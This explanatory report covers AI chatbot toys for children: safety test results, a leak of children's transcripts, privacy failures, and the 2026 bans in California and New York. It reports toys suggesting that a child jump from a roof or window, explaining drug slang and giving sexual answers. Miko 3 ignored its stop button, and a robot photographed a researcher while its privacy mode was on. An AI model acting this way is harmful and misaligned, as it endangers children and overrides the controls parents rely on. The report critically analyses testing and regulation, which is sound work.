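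More than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon said it requires sellers to follow the law and supports appropriate guardrails, and eBay said it continually evaluates its policies. In the statements Daily Voice quotes, neither company agreed to remove the toys.

Chris Byrne, an independent toy consultant, was less worried. He told Tanatarova (2026), in *The Good Life Guide*, that "we're a ways away from that being a concern", because the toy industry mostly uses AI to help with design. That may be true of the large manufacturers, but the number of AI toys listed on Amazon suggests that smaller companies are already selling them.

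### When a safeguard causes the problem

A BBC investigation found that a teddy bear, when asked how babies are made, answered, "I can't help with killing you." TechRadar reports that the bear had apparently misheard. Its seller described it as "perfect" for children as young as three.

If the bear did mishear, its safeguard worked as the manufacturer would have wanted, because the words it detected were a request for help with killing. The child, though, would hear the toy bring up killing for no reason. An adult can guess that the speech recognition failed, but a young child might not. Even Daniel, who was ten, had been unnerved by a much milder refusal.

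This fault would not appear in a test that typed questions straight into the language model. Testers need to use speech, preferably recordings of young children, whose speech is harder to transcribe. When a child says something unclear about a serious subject, the toy might do better to ask the child to repeat it, or to say plainly that it didn't understand.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its January 2026 assessment. Its researchers asked planned questions and played freely with the toys, using accounts that gave the child's age as between 6 and 13. They judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children.

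A tester posing as an eight-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and reminded the tester to be safe. Bondu explained the drug slang "four twenty" to a supposed six-year-old. When a tester told Miko they had a crush on it, the robot described itself blushing.

The assessment found some strengths. The toys usually handled simple requests well when they heard them correctly, and many of them rejected obvious stereotypes.

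In a press release, Common Sense Media recommended that children aged five or under not have AI toys, and that parents use "extreme caution" with children aged 6 to 12. The advice for the youngest children rests mainly on arguments about their development, because the accounts used to test the toys were for children aged 6 and over. The tests therefore don't show whether a toy would give a four-year-old more cautious replies or the same ones, which a younger child would be less able to question.

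Marketplace's *Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds* (December 2026) described research by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The team tried more than 600 prompts on a few toys and judged over a quarter of the replies inappropriate. Marketplace calls the research new, but this figure may not be independent of January's, because the proportions match and the article does not name the toys.

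Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who contributed to the research, said the toys' flattery harms child development, but testing the toys' replies alone can't establish that.

### What the 27% figure means

In the same assessment, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. However, the 27% is a share of replies to testers, while the 4% is a share of parents who knew of at least one bad reply, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

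Suppose 27% of a toy's replies were unsuitable in everyday play, and each reply carried the same risk. The chance that a child would hear at least one within ten replies would be:

1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 0.96

Nearly every family would encounter the problem on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with only 4% of parents reporting it, even though another 33% said they were unsure. The most likely explanation is that adult testers ask riskier questions than most children do, but parents may also miss many replies or have looser standards.

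The parents' figure doesn't show that the toys are safe, either. Even if only one reply in 100 were unsuitable, a child would have a 63% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply in the first 100. Parents are often out of the room, and a young child may not realise that a reply was worth mentioning.

Children might well ask some of the testers' questions. Many wonder where babies come from, and an eight-year-old who likes jumping off a bunk might say so. Other questions were less realistic. Bondu wrongly answered iron instead of neon when one tester asked a question few six-year-olds will ask, which was to name the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a double-digit atomic number.

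Asking AI toys hard questions is still the right way to look for dangerous failures. A company that sells thousands of toys should know whether its safeguards can fail, even if most children never ask a question that makes them fail. But to estimate how often children hear unsuitable replies, researchers would need families' consent to study a random sample of real conversations, and manufacturers already have transcripts of many conversations.

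### Recordings, photographs and transcripts

The data AI toys collect can include voice recordings, transcripts, times of use, analyses of emotional tone, and conclusions about a child's development and interests, according to the Common Sense Media assessment. Some toys listen constantly for a wake word and may also pick up family conversations. Some companies share the data with other businesses or use it to train AI models.

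Privacy settings on AI toys do not always work. Ropet says its Minor Mode stops the Kamomo robot from taking new photographs, but in PIRG's 2026 test the robot photographed a researcher while the mode was on. A parent who had turned it on would have had good reason to think the camera was inactive.

In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio said it keeps transcripts for only 90 days, for quality and safety checks. It also said it gets a parent's consent before processing data and lets parents delete the data at any time through its app. A short storage period limits how much a leak could reveal, but it doesn't protect people talking near the toy from being recorded without their consent.

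Storing transcripts of children's conversations with AI toys can itself put children at risk. WIRED reported in January 2026 that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, could read children's conversations with Bondu's toys by logging in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account. The console also showed children's names and birth dates. Bondu confirmed that more than 50,000 transcripts had been accessible. It took the console offline soon after the researchers reported the problem, restored it with proper access checks, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had looked at the data.

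Neither a child talking to Bondu nor a parent listening in could have noticed this fault. The toy's replies might have been entirely suitable even while strangers could read them. Tests of what a toy says therefore need to be separate from tests of how its maker protects the records.

Parents want privacy, but they also want to know what a toy has said. In Common Sense Media's poll, 83% were concerned about data collection and 42% wanted a toy to save nothing. Another 27% were comfortable with storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% only if the data stayed on the device. If a toy saves nothing, it has no transcripts to leak, but parents can't check conversations they missed. Storing encrypted transcripts on the toy for a few days might satisfy more parents, though a lost or resold toy would then contain the records.

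### Whether a child's ease is evidence of safety

The children's fears partly overlap with the test results. The Seattle children in 2018 feared devices that copied their parents' voices, and by 2026 some online listings advertised toys that could copy a family member's voice. The children also disliked devices they couldn't control, and when a tester pressed Miko 3's stop button twice, the toy resumed the song both times. A child who says a toy won't stop or keeps interrupting may be describing a real fault.

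Children can also find harmless features unsettling. The children in that study disliked a diary app because its large black dot looked like a "black spirit", and they found it creepy for a device to laugh at a joke, but they didn't mind one that made farting noises. These reactions have little to do with whether a device will give dangerous advice or protect a recording.

Children's sense of safety is even weaker evidence of how safe a toy is. Nearly all the children in Lovato's study called their smart speaker safe, and an answer that almost every child gives can't do much to distinguish safer devices from less safe ones. None of the studies here compared children's safety ratings of several toys with the toys' safety test results, which would directly show whether the two are related.

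Judging by the AI bear Kumma, how safe a toy seems to children is unlikely to be connected to how safe it is. Kumma failed PIRG's test in 2025 and cut off unsuitable conversations in 2026. Its safeguards had improved, but a child would notice them only after raising a subject that triggered them. A four-year-old chatting to it about dinosaurs could have felt equally safe in either year.

Yip and colleagues argue that a product should not seem more trustworthy than the system behind it is. They also recognise that a list of features that frighten children could help a company hide a product's risks. A manufacturer could make a toy smaller, softer and less likely to laugh without improving its filters or data security. Children might then feel safer with the toy, even though it would be just as likely to tell them where to find knives.

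## What rules now apply to AI toys, and do they fit the evidence?

California and New York have passed temporary bans on toys that contain companion chatbots, and both should take effect in early 2027. The European Union's new toy safety rules will not apply until 2030, and the British government is still deciding whether to change its own. US federal law protects the data that toys collect from children, but has no specific rules about what a chatbot toy may say.

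The strongest evidence for the state bans is about what some toys say and record. But both laws define the banned toys by their ability to keep up a relationship with a child, and the evidence that such relationships harm children is much weaker.

### California's ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, to keep one for sale, or to offer one to a retailer. Owning or using one remains legal under the bill. The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, made or marketed for children under 16 to play with.

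The ban expires on 1 January 2031, but the text gives no start date. It should start on 1 January 2027, because non-urgent California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026) lists this one as not urgent.

The ban builds on SB 243, a 2025 law described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026). SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. SB 867 uses the same definition of a companion chatbot and the same enforcement system. A person who suffers an injury can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

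### Which products the ban covers

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by seeming human and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

A generative soft toy that chats in character and remembers the child the next day meets every part of this definition, so the ban covers it. It is less certain that the ban covers a similar toy that forgets everything when the child stops playing, because its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a toy if parents can turn its chatbot off, as they can with the latest Miko 3 (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). Such a toy still seems to "include" a chatbot,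 even if a particular child never talks to it.

The ban does not cover an ordinary smart speaker, which is not made for play. The definition also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they do not sustain a relationship or produce replies "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker shaped like an animal and sold for children's play could count as a toy, and its maker would then have to rely on that exemption. The speaker might not qualify, since nearly all the children in Lovato's study found even a plain smart speaker friendly.

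The ban does not cover a classroom kit that a child trains with labelled pictures if the kit only sorts new pictures into groups, because it holds no conversation. It is less clear whether the ban covers a kit in which children write a character for a language model, as they did with ToyTalk. ToyTalk was software on a school computer, not a physical toy. If a company put the same software inside a teddy bear and sold it for play, the ban would probably apply, because the law has no general exemption for education.

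### The arguments in the legislature

*SB 867* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the arguments for and against the bill. Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted time to develop safety rules before more children had AI toys. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored it, argued that neither research nor safeguards had kept pace with the technology. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics said the toys simulate emotional attachment and that young children may not understand that they are talking to a machine.

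PIRG's tests of the Kumma bear gave the supporters direct evidence about toys, but much of their other evidence concerned older children or different products. Padilla cited the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot in an app. The pediatricians cited a survey about young people's use of AI companions. Children Now cited the 2017 pilot by Druga and colleagues to support the claim that children may follow a device's harmful recommendations, but the pilot did not test this. In the later experiment that tested it, the doll Cayla could not get children to disobey an adult.

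The Civil Justice Association of California objected that the definition of a toy was too broad and would lead to lawsuits over its meaning. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy.

Lawmakers partly addressed the first objection. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show that lawmakers lowered the age limit from 18 to 16 and changed what counts as a toy. An earlier draft covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play, while the final law also covers products marketed for play. The wider definition matters for the Amazon listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the age as 16 or over. Lawmakers did not add the word "knowingly", so a shop may be liable for a toy whose chatbot it did not know about.

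### New York's version

On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story*. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect 90 days after becoming law, on 22 February 2027. Neither state's ban therefore covers toys bought for Christmas 2026.

New York's law covers a narrower age range but is easier to enforce. It applies to toys for children aged 12 or younger, following the federal definition of a children's toy. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was injured. In California, a parent who finds a banned toy on sale may have no case if their child has not been harmed. A family might also struggle to prove that a conversation with a toy injured a four-year-old.

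### Federal, European and British rules

The main US federal rule is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which applies to online services for children under 13, including connected toys. A company must get a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal information, and must let the parent review and delete it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, tightened the requirements on security and on how long companies keep data, and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. These requirements address failures like Bondu's exposed transcripts, but they don't restrict what a toy says to a child, so a toy that explains how to light a match could still comply.

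Members of Congress had also introduced a bill on AI toys by June 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

The EU's new toy safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), came into force on 1 January 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 1 August 2030. Until then, a 2009 directive applies. According to the new regulation's preamble, manufacturers should consider mental health risks, where appropriate, when they assess the safety of connected toys. The regulation covers products for play by children under 14, even if they have other purposes, so a learning robot marketed as fun could count as a toy.

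However, the regulation sets no specific requirements for AI hazards and leaves them to the EU's AI Act. That act's strictest duties will apply to AI in products such as toys from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the toy regulation's preamble, these duties apply to a toy if its AI is a "safety component" and the toy needs an outside assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have since narrowed this term to AI that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety.

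A storytelling chatbot in a toy is not there to keep a child safe, so the toy could avoid the strictest duties under both laws unless regulators decided that dangerous advice is a failure that endangers health. The EU's AI Act already bans systems that exploit a person's age to cause significant harm, and toys with radio functions must already protect privacy, as EdLaw's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* notes.

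Britain has general toy safety rules but none written for chatbots. A minister said in December 2025 that the government would review whether these rules needed to change because of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade's *Call for Evidence*, which closed on 6 October 2026, asked whether the whole country should follow the EU's new regulation. Most of the regulation will apply in Northern Ireland anyway under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on the region's trade.

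Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that in November 52 MPs and peers asked the business secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI toys until they are proven safe. The government was already investigating a plush rabbit, sold for children aged three and up, that had given campaigners sexual answers. Mortimer (2026) also reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the rabbit was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

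### What the Cambridge researchers propose

The University of Cambridge says the researchers who observed children with Gabbo want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend them or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, and safety labels that parents can recognise. They also urge manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before putting the toys on sale. They did not ask for a ban. MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026) adds that, as a means of enforcement, only developers who follow the recommendations should get access to AI models for toys. This could work well because a small toy company usually pays a larger company for its language model, and the larger company can cut off access.

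The limit on friendship would need careful wording. In the Boston experiment, calling the robot Tega a friend made no detectable difference to what children said about it, so a rule against the word "friend" on the box might achieve little. A rule about behaviour would be easier to test, because examiners could check whether a toy asks for secrets, says it loves the child, or objects when the child wants to stop playing.

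A chatbot toy can change after it passes a safety test. Kumma's safeguards improved within a year, but an update could also weaken a toy's safeguards. A useful safety label would apply to one version of the software, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the test after changing the model. The test would also need to include long spoken conversations.

### Matching the rules to the harms

| Possible harm | Strength of the evidence | Rules and proposals that address it |
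|---|---|---|
| Sexual or dangerous replies | Strong that some toys give them; unknown how often children hear them | State bans; safety labels; possibly the EU regulation from 2030 |
| Leaked or unwanted recordings | Strong that both have happened | COPPA; EU privacy rules; Cambridge's privacy proposal; state bans |
| Poor responses to a child's feelings | Moderate: researchers saw them in a small study | Testing with children; possibly the EU's mental health assessment |
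| Distress when a company shuts a toy down | Moderate: videos show it but not how common it is | State bans, by preventing new sales |
| Unhealthy dependence on a toy | Weak: children show affection, but nobody has measured lasting harm | State bans; Cambridge's limits on friendship |
| Less time with other people | Very weak: nobody has measured it in young children | State bans |

A ban addresses every harm in the table by stopping families from buying the toys. But California's definition does not closely match the strongest evidence. A toy that answers questions without any personality or memory might be allowed even if it tells a child where to find knives, while a toy that remembers the child is banned no matter how good its filters and data security are.

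None of the narrower rules covers what happened to Moxie's owners. A law could require companies to give notice before they close a toy's servers, or to keep the toy's basic functions working after the servers close.

### What a pause gains and costs

A pause prevents exposure while the benefits remain unproven. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that a pause gives companies and regulators time to work out what role, if any, AI should have in children's lives. Cross said that truly educational toys could have a place, but that current products are mostly general-purpose chatbots.

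Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban removes any incentive to compete on safety, because no safeguard would make these toys legal. It also predicts that lawmakers will be no closer to a set of rules when the ban ends. But companies can still sell in most other states and abroad, which weakens the point about incentives. Competition has also had uneven results so far, since FoloToy improved Kumma after bad publicity while Alilo's rabbit failed again.

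The prediction about wasted time is harder to dismiss, because SB 867 neither pays for research nor requires anyone to write a safety standard by 2031. *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes, 2026) says a task force of state agencies would study the toys during New York's ban, but the text of the New York bill does not create one.

Researchers can still study toys that families already own, or work in places where shops sell them. But California also bans making the toys, with no exception for research, so a university there could break the law by building its own talking toy to compare a safer design with an ordinary one. An exemption for supervised studies would remove that problem without putting the toys back in shops.

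How much children would lose under SB 867 probably depends on their age. A three-year-old without a chatbot toy still has other toys and people to play with, and no trial has shown that the chatbot toy would teach the child more. A 12-year-old who finds socializing difficult might lose more, since parents reported that the robot Kiwi helped some autistic children talk to classmates. But many older children can use similar chatbots through apps, which SB 867 does not ban.

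The evidence therefore supports a pause for preschoolers better than one that extends to age 15. Lawmakers could also allow each toy back on sale once it passes independent tests of its conversations and data security. That would give manufacturers a reason to make safer toys before 2031 and give researchers better toys to study.
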